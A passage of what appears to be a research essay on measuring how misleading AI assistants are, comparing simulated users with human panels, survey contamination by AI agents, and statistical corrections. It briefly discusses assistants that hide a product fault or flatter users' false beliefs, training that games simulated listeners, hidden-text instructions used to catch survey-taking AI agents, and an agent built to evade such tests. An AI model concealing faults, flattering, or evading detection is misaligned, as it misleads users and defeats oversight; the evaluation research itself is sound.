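Simulated users seem to ask more questions than people do. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found questions in 18.8% of simulated users' turns and 9.8% of people's. If each buyer sends four more messages after the first reply, each message contains a question at these rates, and any question reveals the fault, then 57% of simulated buyers and 34% of real ones learn about the gearbox. The average score would be −0.04 in the simulation and +0.12 among people. An assistant that refused to discuss the car's condition would score 0 with both, so it would rank worse in the simulation, but better among people, than the assistant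 that hid the fault.

Most real questions would be about something else. If only half of them brought out the fault, the scores would be +0.13 and +0.23, and the simulation would understate the harm but would not reverse the ranking.

### Real and simulated customers

τ-bench (tau-bench) tests whether an AI agent can handle customer-service requests, such as changing a flight or returning an order. A language model normally plays the customer from written instructions, and a program checks whether the agent left the company's database in the right state. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer instead. They used the same 165 tasks and the same agent, GPT-5.2, and compared these people with 31 simulators.

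The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, in up to 77.8% of conversations. Four models fine-tuned for user simulation or human-like behaviour gave lower success rates than people did, but the researchers attribute this to trouble following the task instructions.

The transcripts suggest why simulated customers were easier to serve. The table gives the share of the customer's messages with each feature.

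| Customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switched to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a person returning an air purifier gave only a name and postcode when asked, and later did not know which order it was. The conversation took eight turns, compared with three when GPT-4o played the same customer and wrote in full sentences.

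Simulated users also rated the agent more favorably than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall performance.

More capable models were not reliably more faithful, except within the GPT family. In a small test on 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite but now expressed uncertainty twice as often as people. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. Different groups of people score 92.7 when compared with each other.

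The participants were playing a role, which may have made them more patient than actual customers would be. The researchers also kept only conversations that a language-model judge accepted as good role-playing. That probably removed some of the carelessness and confusion of real customers.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun et al., 2026) compares seven simulated users with real people on the same tasks. The tasks come from 1,000 conversations that people had with chatbots for their own purposes, so the people were not role-playing. People wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while the six prompted simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102. Simulated users also tended to disclose more about themselves and to praise the chatbot more. The seventh, a model trained on real users' messages, was closest to people on most measures, although some of the test conversations came from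 the collection it had trained on.

Neither study provides much evidence about users who leave early. Liu and colleagues selected conversations with at least four user turns and did not let simulated users stop before the fourth, so both sides of the comparison leave out people who accept one misleading answer and close the window.

Similar wording is also a poor guide to whether a simulator behaves like a real user. *UXBench Pro* (2026) found that retrieval, which supplies a simulator with relevant material, made messages more similar to real users' messages for 11 of 12 models, but improved the match with users' explicit signals for only three of the ten models with complete results. *The Average Patient* (2026) similarly found that simulated psychiatric patients and real respondents with the same total score on a questionnaire differed in their answers to individual items, in a way that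 the distribution of total scores did not reveal.

### Success rates by simulator and by user

Seshadri and colleagues also used τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. On 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, with nothing else changed.

They then tested 18 of the tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o had attempted every task five times with a copy of itself as the customer, and the researchers chose three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. Each participant did four tasks. The researchers measured the gap between simulated and human success at each of these levels and averaged the gaps, weighting each level by the number of human attempts. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in all four countries.

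| Participants | Average gap from simulation (points) | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |

Success rates did not differ significantly between countries, but they did between the two American groups (50.6% against 39.4% across all ages). The gap was widest among people over 55 (52.1% against 33.4%), although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. The researchers recruited white speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups.

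Some of each gap is probably regression to the mean. The researchers appear to have sorted the tasks by the same five runs that supplied the simulated success rates. A task that the agent completes 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing all five runs and being placed in the "0%" group, where people would seem to do surprisingly well. People's actual success rate on that group was 30.8%. The comparison between groups of participants is more reliable because everyone drew from the same 18 tasks.

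The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users to see who was at fault. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones, while the user alone was at fault in 40.0% and 62.2%. People misunderstood things or followed the instructions only in part, so an assistant that is easy to misunderstand would look better in simulation than with real users.

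### Objecting to the assistant

People can also protect themselves from a misleading answer by objecting to it. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) uses 1,777 real conversations in which a ChatGPT model had clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. A simulator, GPT-6 Luna, read each conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. Another model labelled whether each real and simulated message pushed back, meaning that the user doubted or rejected what the assistant said or insisted on their own position.

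Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while the simulator pushed back after 27.1% of each. The simulator's reactions depended mainly on whether a language model judged the assistant to be right.

| Assistant's reply | Real users pushed back | GPT-6 Luna pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges the user, judged correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenges the user, judged incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
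| Endorses the user, judged correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorses the user, judged incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

The last row matters most for misleadingness. When an assistant agrees with a user's false belief, the user rarely objects and probably leaves more convinced. This simulator objected more than half the time, sometimes correcting the false belief it was supposed to hold. Each objection gives the assistant a chance to retract, so a flattering assistant would look less misleading than it is.

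Three other simulators came closer to people. People pushed back more often after challenges than after endorsements, by about 12 points. The gap was 8 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 17 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 20 for Claude Opus 5.5. But all three pushed back too often overall, and Sonnet 5.5 did so after half of all challenges. Huang tested the Claude models on only 200 conversations.

The finding that GPT-6 Luna ignores disagreement is less certain than the finding that it reacts to errors. After a challenge, the simulator often replied that the assistant had misread its request. If all such replies count as pushback, its response to disagreement is about as strong as people's. If about half count, as Huang estimates, its response is 5 to 8 points weaker than people's instead of 12. The effect of correctness appeared under every definition. However, no person labelled the messages by Huang's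 criteria, and the study did not assign challenges and endorsements at random.

Showing the simulator real users' replies from similar conversations did not make it respond to disagreement as people do. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, worked better. The share of mistaken endorsements it objected to fell from 56.6% to 41.3%, still several times the human rate.

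### A completed task and a correct belief

Most of this evidence concerns what users do or whether a task succeeds. τ-bench counts a conversation as a success if the database ends up correct, whatever the customer believes. In the study with 451 people, participants judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the grading program marked as failures. The researchers take this as a sign that the program is too strict, and other researchers have found faults in τ-bench's tasks. But some participants may have wrongly believed that their request had gone through, and the success rate doesn't show how many.

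Moore and colleagues tracked people's beliefs turn by turn in conversation, but mostly on subjective propositions that have no correct answer.

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, come closer to measuring how accurate people's beliefs are. They recruited people online to answer multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning after chatting with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, and paid them a bonus for each correct answer. The participants' choices show which option they thought most likely after the conversation, but not how sure they were.

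GPT-4o was on average 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama when the models answered the questions alone. People who consulted GPT-4o were only 5 to 9 points more accurate than people who consulted Llama. Much of GPT-4o's advantage disappeared because people did not paste in the question and often asked a related one that left out something essential. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations where GPT-4o always answered the full question correctly on its own but the person ended up with a wrong answer. The model had given the person the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong answer in 21%.

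They then tested whether GPT-4o, playing the user, could predict how accurate people would be on each question after talking to each model. The table shows the correlation between its predictions and people's actual accuracy on questions held out from fine-tuning.

| Basis of the prediction | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers alone, with no user | 0.49 | 0.61 |
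| A prompted simulated user | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| The same simulator, fine-tuned on people's conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The prompted simulator predicted people's accuracy less well than a test with no user. It could not reproduce their mistakes and greatly overestimated how often people would be right. Fine-tuning helped, but the training and test conversations involved the same kind of participant, the same subjects and the same two assistants, so the fine-tuned simulator may do worse when any of these change.

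### Premise 3

Premise 3 of the argument for substitution is that simulated listeners also form the same beliefs as an assistant's intended users in conversation, or at least rank answers in the same order. The claim about beliefs is not always true for simulators that work from a prompt alone. People who talked to GPT-4o or Llama reached wrong answers that such a simulator did not.

Comparisons between assistants might still hold if simulated users were too easy on every assistant by the same amount. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that they are. One simulator completed 62.8% of its workflows correctly when the assistant reported only success or failure, and 92.8% when the assistant also restated what it had just tried. The restatement served as the simulator's memory. A comparison could therefore favor an assistant that restates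 its actions, even though people may not need the reminders as much. A version of the simulator that tracked its own history was much less sensitive to the assistant's style, so developers can largely fix this fault.

None of these studies had both people and simulated users talk to the same assistants about matters of fact and then compared how their beliefs changed. Until someone does, a developer can avoid errors from simulated questioning by having people hold the conversations and using a model only to estimate their final beliefs, as in the PUPPET study. The model must still estimate those beliefs well, and each new assistant needs new conversations with people.

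## Whom crowdworker panels represent

Researchers can check a simulated listener only against people, whom they mostly recruit from online platforms that pay small sums per task. If these workers react to answers differently than an assistant's users do, the human scores will be wrong, and so will any simulation fitted to them.

For this purpose, a panel is *representative* if each answer misleads its members as much as it misleads the assistant's intended users. Matching the users' ages and sexes is neither necessary nor sufficient. If age and sex make no difference to how people interpret an answer, a panel of women in their thirties gives the right score. Even a panel that matches the users exactly on both gives the wrong score if its members are much more used to chatbots, for example.

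### Who takes part

Costello et al., Kim et al. and Steyvers et al. all recruited Americans, and Pohl et al. recruited people in the UK. This partly reflects where crowdworkers live. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that Prolific has about 102,000 active members in the United States, 53,500 in the UK and 12,800 in Canada. Prolific had too few Nigerian participants for Seshadri et al., so they used snowball sampling, in which participants recruit people they know. Outside the United States they could recruit only people aged 18 to 34, and all their participants had to be proficient in English.

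Panel members are also used to taking part in studies. The 408 Prolific workers whose records Sehgal and colleagues studied had each started about 1,750 tasks on average, over up to three years. All of them were regular ChatGPT users who had agreed to donate data, so other members may do fewer. But *opt-in* panels, which anyone can join, seem to attract frequent participants in general. According to *Public opinion trends in American society*, their members take more surveys than members of *probability panels*, whom researchers select at random from the population. Someone who has taken part in hundreds of studies has seen planted falsehoods before, and probably distrusts an AI answer in a study more than an ordinary user would, which would make answers look less misleading than they are.

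For their experiment on assistants with hidden incentives, Shen and colleagues recruited a panel that was good by the usual standards. Its 1,035 members came from the US and the UK, were nearly evenly split by sex, had a mean age of 42, and covered a broad range of education and income. About 75% were White or European, and 72% used AI frequently or daily. They had moderate to high trust in AI as a source of information but were more sceptical about relying on it for advice, as the experiment had them do. People who choose to ask a chatbot for advice are presumably less sceptical, so the hidden incentives might have influenced them more.

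### Answers that come from a chatbot

A panel may also contain answers from AI. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish people who ask a chatbot for help, AI agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that have accounts on a platform and take surveys without human involvement. Much of the disagreement about how common AI answers are comes from confusing these three cases.

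Sehgal and colleagues made the most direct measurement of the first kind by matching workers' donated ChatGPT histories with the times when they were doing Prolific tasks. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for an answer at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those ChatGPT-assisted submissions. The rate did not rise detectably between December 2022 and February 2026. The 1% estimate could be too low, because 76.5% of the workers also used other AI services, whose histories the researchers did not collect. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because the sample excluded people who rarely use ChatGPT.

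Studies that record keystrokes give higher figures. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) examined 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025 and found that about 9% had submitted text they could not have typed. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms that summer and suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Both studies used surveys with open-ended questions, which make pasting more likely, while Sehgal and colleagues covered every kind of task. Participants are less tempted to use AI on a belief slider, but the risk remains, since more than half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's own detector doesn't screen.

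The newest figures on AI agents come from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on people tested in person, and kept the five that people nearly always passed and agents often failed. One hides an instruction in transparent text, which a program reads but a person does not see. The table shows how many respondents failed at least one of the five.

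| Source of respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate was not significantly higher than the in-person rate. The tests can also flag people who paste text, so these figures do not count only agents. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter check on 5,200 respondents and found agents in 11–16% of responses from Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. Prolific funded that study and built the detector. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the political scientist Sean Westwood points out that outsiders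 cannot verify the result because Prolific has not released the tool. Zhang and colleagues' finding for Prolific is therefore useful support. An agent built with full knowledge of their tests escaped detection every time, but it cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1, a deterrent that will weaken as AI gets cheaper.

Amazon Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September 2026. Many published results depend on it, including the test of LACIE with five annotators, which nobody can now repeat there.

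Participants who get their answers from a chatbot most likely make a speaker look less misleading, because the chatbot will often give them the right answer whatever the study's text said. The participants that Asher and colleagues flagged outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, and in their simulations undetected cheating at this level shrank observed effects by 10%. If 9% of listeners don't change their ratings because a chatbot supplied both, a true misleadingness score of +0.10 becomes +0.091. People who click at random also add noise around zero.

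*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found that requests and technical hurdles reduced crowdworkers' use of language models but didn't end it. Screening people out afterwards can remove valid respondents too. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three screening methods on 11,114 respondents for the Pew Research Center. One method, which kept only people who matched a register of voters, increased error because it removed valid respondents. A literature review by NORC, an American survey research organisation, cites warnings that strict exclusion rules remove people prone to lapses of attention. If such people are also easier to mislead, these rules make AI answers look less misleading. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*,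 expect biometric identity checks to drive away undocumented workers, political minorities and others with reason to avoid a register.

### Reweighting a panel

Suppose assistant A's answers mislead frequent AI users by 0.02 on average and everyone else by 0.12. If 72% of a panel are frequent users, the panel's average score is 0.72 × 0.02 + 0.28 × 0.12 = 0.048. If only 30% of the intended users are frequent users, the average among all intended users is 0.09, nearly twice as high. Assistant B, in the second row, misleads the two groups more evenly.

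| | Frequent AI users | Others | Panel (72% frequent) | Intended users (30% frequent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | +0.02 | +0.12 | +0.048 | +0.090 |
| Assistant B | +0.08 | +0.06 | +0.074 | +0.066 |

The panel makes A look better, but the intended users would be better off with B.

*Reweighting* corrects this by counting people from under-represented groups more heavily. Here each frequent user counts 0.30/0.72 = 0.42 times and every other participant 0.70/0.28 = 2.5 times, which gives the right score for both assistants. The weighted scores are less precise, so a panel of 1,035 is roughly as informative as 552 people recruited in the right proportions.

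The correction works only if panel members respond like the intended users in the same group, and researchers can't check whether the two differ in traits they did not record. Suppose the infrequent AI users consist of careful readers, whom A misleads by 0.08, and hasty ones, whom it misleads by 0.28. If 80% of the infrequent users on the panel are careful, their average is the 0.12 in the table. If only half of the infrequent users among the intended users are careful, their average is 0.18, and A's true score is 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.18 = 0.132. The reweighted panel still gives 0.09, and researchers can't detect the error from their data. Practised survey-takers are probably more careful than most people, so an error of this kind seems likely.

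Reweighting can even make a panel worse. According to Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) on bogus respondents, people who rush through surveys for money disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers want more of both. Researchers who give extra weight to a scarce group may therefore give extra weight to people who did not read the AI's answer.

The weights also depend on whom the score is meant to describe. An assistant's users are not a cross-section of the country, so a panel full of frequent AI users may resemble them better than a national sample would. A developer must also decide whether to count people or answers. If frequent users make up 30% of users but each ask ten times as many questions as the others, they receive 81% of the answers, and A's average score per answer is only 0.039. This figure correctly describes the typical answer, just as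 the per-user average correctly describes the typical user.

### What the setting changes

Even the intended users might respond differently in a study than at home. Most of what follows about the direction of the bias is inferred from experiments designed for other purposes.

Payment makes participants read more attentively than ordinary users. A participant who must rate a claim reads the whole answer, including a caveat in the last line that a user might skip, so the study understates how misleading the answer is. If the answer is a long, persuasive argument that few users would finish, the study overstates how misleading it is. Shen and colleagues required at least five exchanges, which gave the assistant time to persuade participants who would otherwise have left after one.

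Participants in most studies also have nothing to lose if an answer is wrong, so they have little reason to check it. In Kim and colleagues' medical study, most people who saw AI answers reported doing no web search of their own. Patients deciding about their own treatment would probably check more often, in which case the study overstates the harm. Danry and colleagues found different results for headlines and trivia, which is weak evidence that the stakes matter.

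Invented questions may instead lead a panel to understate an effect. Participants in the hidden-incentive study chose from a prepared list of complaints, including "I feel lonely and like I have no one to talk to", and rated the statement that AI can provide emotional support. A lonely person has a reason to want that statement to be true, while someone who picks the complaint to earn a fee can judge the chatbot with more detachment. The panel might well understate the effect on lonely people, who matter most here.

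A panel's score depends on its time limit. Wen and colleagues' three-minute limit overstates how misleading the answers would be to someone with an afternoon to spend on them, but could understate it for someone who glances at a reply on a phone.

Band and colleagues told their annotators to ignore prior knowledge. People who do this are easier to sway, so the scores overstate how much bad answers would mislead ordinary users and how much good answers would inform them.

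Leaving out people who already know the answer has a similar effect. LACIE's test dropped about a fifth of its questions because people already knew the answers. If the AI's answers would not have swayed those people, a score of +0.10 among the rest corresponds to about +0.08 among everyone. The exclusion is reasonable if users only ask what they don't know, but some people ask a chatbot to confirm something they half remember, and that knowledge can help them resist a misleading answer.

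Researchers could measure each of these effects by randomly assigning participants to conditions. For example, half of a panel could bring their own questions while the other half receive questions of the same kind from the researchers.

### The case for convenience panels

Researchers who use *convenience panels*, meaning whoever is easy to recruit, can point out that they are estimating the effect of a message, not how common an opinion is. If a message affects everyone about equally, any panel will show the effect. *Generalizability of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimates Across Samples* (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, 2018) compared 27 survey experiments with repetitions on different samples. Results from national and convenience samples corresponded closely, and the main reason seemed to be that effects differed little between subgroups.

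Gordon and colleagues found that platforms that recruit and manage their own members gave better data than marketplaces that pool respondents from many suppliers. This difference in data quality was several times larger than the effect of agents or AI assistance. The platforms with their own members cost more per respondent but less per usable response.

The critics' best evidence is about estimates of levels, such as the share of a population that gives a particular answer. In a 2023 benchmarking study by Pew Research Center, the errors of opt-in samples were nearly twice as large for young adults and for Hispanic adults as for the general population. A defender can reply that these errors cancel out when researchers compare randomly assigned groups.

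Differences in starting belief between the panel and the users cancel out when researchers measure shifts in belief, but not when they compute misleadingness scores, because the change in squared error depends on where the listener started. Suppose an answer lowers everyone's belief in a true claim by 0.2. The answer scores +0.08 for a listener who started at 0.9 and +0.24 for one who started at 0.5. A panel that is better informed than the users will therefore give too low a score even if the answer moves everyone equally. Researchers could reduce this error by taking starting beliefs from a probability sample and using the convenience panel only for the shifts.

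AI answers also may not affect everyone in the same way. The experiments that Coppock and colleagues compared predate AI assistants, whose effect depends partly on how well a person can use them. Seshadri and colleagues found that the same agent succeeded much more often with speakers of one American dialect than with speakers of another. A convenience panel is probably good enough for deciding which of two wordings misleads more, if there is no reason to think that groups respond differently to them, but it is poor evidence for a claim such as "this assistant misleads its users by 0.05".

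### The average listener or the most easily misled

An average can hide a group that an assistant harms badly. Suppose an assistant's answers score −0.03 for 95% of its users and +0.40 for the other 5%. The average is −0.0085, so the assistant informs people on average and scores better than one that leaves everyone's beliefs unchanged. That might be acceptable for film trivia, but most people would surely want to know about the 5% if the questions were about medicines.

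Easily misled people are hard to identify because individual scores vary by chance. If this variation has a standard deviation of 0.25, about one person in twenty will score above +0.41 even when the assistant misleads nobody. Researchers therefore have to give each participant several answers and see who is misled repeatedly. Searching for the worst-affected group afterwards is also unreliable. If 300 people are split into ten groups of 30 and the assistant misleads none of them, the worst group will still score +0.07 on average. Researchers therefore need to name the groups in advance and recruit enough people from each.

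The platforms may not have enough people in those groups. Seshadri and colleagues had trouble recruiting older speakers of African American Vernacular English, the group their agent served worst. Paid panels of adults include no children and probably few people who are confused, in crisis or unable to read the instructions. Researchers will have to recruit these groups elsewhere, such as through clinics or community organisations.

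Reporting only the score of the most easily misled group would also be a mistake. A developer who optimised for that group alone might hedge every answer, which would lead more experienced users to reject right answers along with wrong ones. A developer should publish the average, weighted to match the intended users, alongside the scores of a few groups chosen in advance for how much a false belief would harm them.

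## Correcting simulated scores with a small human sample

If people read a small random sample of the answers that simulated listeners have scored, a researcher can measure how far off the simulated scores are on average and correct for it.

### Adding the average gap

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes this correction for any problem with many predictions but few real observations. *S* is an answer's misleadingness score with simulated listeners, and *H* is its score with people. Simulated listeners score all *N* answers, and people read *n* of them.

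corrected average = (mean of S over all *N* answers) + (mean of H − S over the *n* answers with both scores)

Suppose simulated listeners give 5,000 answers an average score of 0.12. The researcher picks 200 of these answers at random and has people read them. On those 200, the simulated listeners average 0.11 and the people 0.17. The simulated scores are therefore 0.06 too low on average in this sample, so the corrected average for all 5,000 answers is 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.18.

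The first term covers every answer, so chance hardly affects it, but it contains any bias the simulated listeners have. The second term, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the *rectifier*, estimates that bias, but it is noisier because it comes from only 200 answers.

The same sum can be written as 0.17 + (0.12 − 0.11). This form starts from the average human score and uses the simulation only to adjust for how the 200 answers differ from the full 5,000. The simulation rates the 200 as slightly less misleading on average, so the estimate rises by 0.01. Adding 0.3 to every simulated score would not change the result, because an error common to all answers cancels out.

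### How precise the corrected average is

The variance of the corrected average is

Var(H − S)/*n* + Var(S)/*N*

The first part is the uncertainty about the gap and the second is the uncertainty in the simulated average. (The formula treats the 200 and the 5,000 as separate samples, but the overlap makes almost no difference here.)

Suppose the human scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the simulated scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, and the two correlate at 0.4. Then Var(H − S) is 0.0625 + 0.0225 − 2 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.055. The first part of the formula is 0.000275 and the second is 0.0000045, about sixty times smaller. Another 50,000 simulated scores would barely improve the estimate, and only more human readings would help much.

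| Estimate | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated listeners alone, 5,000 answers | 0.12 | 0.116 to 0.124 |
| People alone, 200 answers | 0.17 | 0.135 to 0.205 |
| Corrected average | 0.18 | 0.147 to 0.213 |
| Corrected average, best weight | 0.177 | 0.145 to 0.209 |

The simulation alone gives by far the narrowest interval, but it does not overlap the others. The corrected interval is only slightly narrower than the one from people alone.

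The correction can make the estimate less precise. If the simulated scores vary as much as the human ones, Var(H − S) is smaller than Var(H) only when the correlation between the two sets of scores is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.4, the corrected average has 20% more variance than the average of the human scores alone.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the simulated scores a weight λ:

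corrected average = (mean of H over the *n* answers) + λ × (mean of S over all *N* − mean of S over the *n*)

The estimate is the average of the human scores when λ = 0 and the original correction when λ = 1. When *N* is very large, the best λ is Cov(H, S)/Var(S), which is 0.67 in the example.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, show how much the weight matters. They used small language models to predict people's answers to three survey questions, on daily calorie intake, living standards and the Supreme Court. They tried four prediction methods and corrected the averages with 100 human answers per question. Without weighting, the corrected averages were less precise than the 100 human answers alone in all 12 combinations of method and question, losing 14% to 73% of the effective sample size. With the weight chosen from the data,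 they were more precise in all 12, gaining 1% to 14%.

### What the correlation is worth

With the best weight and very many simulated scores, the variance is

Var(H) × (1 − ρ²)/*n*

where ρ is the correlation between human and simulated scores. The simulation thus removes a share ρ² of the variance, and the researcher can do without the same share of the human sample.

| Correlation | Human sample saved | Human readings needed to match 1,000 without simulation |
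|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 910 |
| 0.4 | 16% | 840 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 750 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 510 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 190 |

In the PUPPET study, the models that predicted people's belief shifts from real conversations reached correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, which would reduce the human sample needed by 14% to 21%.

Savings in practice have been similar. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, apply the method to experiments and measure its benefit by *effective sample size*, the number of human participants who would give the same precision without a simulation. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects*, they added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. By the formula, this gain and the best result of Krsteski and colleagues both correspond to a correlation of about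 0.35.

Better models may raise the correlation, but chance variation between people limits how high it can go. In the earlier example, even a perfect simulation had a correlation of only 0.71 with the averages of 25 people. Its correlation with one person's scores would be 0.20, for a saving of 4%.

With 25 people per answer the saving rises to half, but this is misleading. Scoring 200 answers this way takes 5,000 readings, and 5,000 people who each read a different answer, covering the whole set, would give an equally precise average without any simulation. To save more, a simulator has to predict how people differ from one another, for example by using their starting beliefs.

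The correction can also make a score less accurate when the human sample is very small, because the researcher has to estimate the weight from that sample. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic write that their intervals "always improve" on those from human data alone, but their proof is for large samples. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate that for normally distributed data, the weighted correction helps only if the correlation is above 1/√(*n* − 2). That threshold is 0.07 for 200 readings and 0.24 for 20. A researcher who wants a separate score for a group that supplied only 20 of the readings could therefore easily get a less accurate score by using the simulation.

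Mani and colleagues also show that using the same readings to choose the weight and compute the average tends to make the intervals too narrow. The usual remedy is to choose the weight on one half of the readings, apply it to the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. For normally distributed data, this remedy raises the threshold for 20 readings to 0.35.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* raises the question of whether a researcher with enough human data to estimate the gap would do just as well with that data alone. For estimating a single average, with correlations like those measured so far, they often would. The simulation is more worthwhile when each human reading is expensive, for instance when the listeners have to be doctors. The size of the gap is also useful in itself. In the example, it shows that the simulation missed a third of the assistant's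 misleadingness.

### Comparing two assistants

Suppose the assistant above is A, and simulated listeners give another assistant, B, an average of 0.15. A then ranks as less misleading in the simulation. But if the gap for B is only 0.01, the corrected averages are 0.18 for A and 0.16 for B, which reverses the order. With 200 human readings per assistant, the standard error of the difference is about 0.023, so the reversed order could also be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 1,050 human readings per assistant with the simulation and 1,250 without it.

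van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, provide software for such comparisons. It can give each group its own weight, which helps when the simulator predicts reactions to one assistant better than to the other. It can also use predictions of how the same listener would react to both versions, which reduces the noise if the two predictions tend to rise and fall together.

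The software also calculates how to split a budget between human responses and predictions. In its example, a human response costs $5, a prediction costs one cent, and the budget is $5,000. The best plan uses 970 people and 15,000 predictions, which gives a standard error 28% lower than 1,000 people alone. But van Loon and Kanopka generated the example's data with correlations of about 0.64 and 0.77 between predictions and human responses. At a correlation of 0.4, the same plan would estimate a single average about as precisely as 1,140 human readings, compared with the 1,000 that the budget would buy without predictions.

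### The scores of single answers

The correction applies only to the average. Adding 0.06 to all 5,000 simulated scores corrects the mean but doesn't change the order of the answers, so it doesn't help a developer find the assistant's most misleading ones. In the example, H − S has a standard deviation of 0.23, so a person's score for one answer will typically differ from the corrected simulated score by about that much.

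The correction also doesn't make simulated listeners safer to train against, because adding the same constant to every answer's reward doesn't change which answers training favours.

### When the gap changes

In the basic method, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues assume that the *n* answers and the *N* answers come from the same distribution. Drawing the 200 answers at random from the 5,000 ensures this, but only for those 5,000.

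Suppose the developer then trains a new speaker against the simulated listeners, and the listeners' average score falls from 0.12 to 0.02. Adding the old gap of 0.06 gives a corrected score of 0.08, so the score would appear to have improved greatly from 0.18. But if people's average has fallen only to 0.16, the gap has grown to 0.14. Training against simulated listeners tends to widen the gap, so each new speaker needs new human readings.

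A change in the mix of topics has a similar effect. Suppose a fifth of the 5,000 answers are about medicines, where the gap is 0.18, and the rest are about film trivia, where it is 0.03. The average gap is 0.06, as in the example. If half of next month's questions are about medicines, the average gap will rise to 0.105, and the old correction will understate how misleading the assistant is. Researchers can measure the medical gap more precisely by having people read a larger share of the medical answers, as long as they know each answer's chance of selection and weight the readings accordingly.

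The people also have to come from the population of intended users. If panel members are on average 0.04 harder to mislead than users, the corrected score will be 0.04 too low. Adding simulated scores will not fix this error, and the confidence interval will not reflect it. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes a method by Guerdan and colleagues for human samples that are not random. The method remains valid if either its model of how people entered the sample or its model of their responses is correct. Like reweighting, it can fail if the panel and the users differ in traits that nobody recorded.

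The formulas also assume independent readings, so the intervals would be too narrow if the 200 readings came from a panel as small as LACIE's five annotators.

Finally, researchers must not train or tune the simulator on the human readings they use to check it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the method's validity depends on this separation. If a developer tries twenty prompts on the 200 answers and keeps the one that best matches people, the gap between simulated and human scores will be small on those answers, partly by luck, and larger on the other 4,800.

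### Fitting the simulator instead

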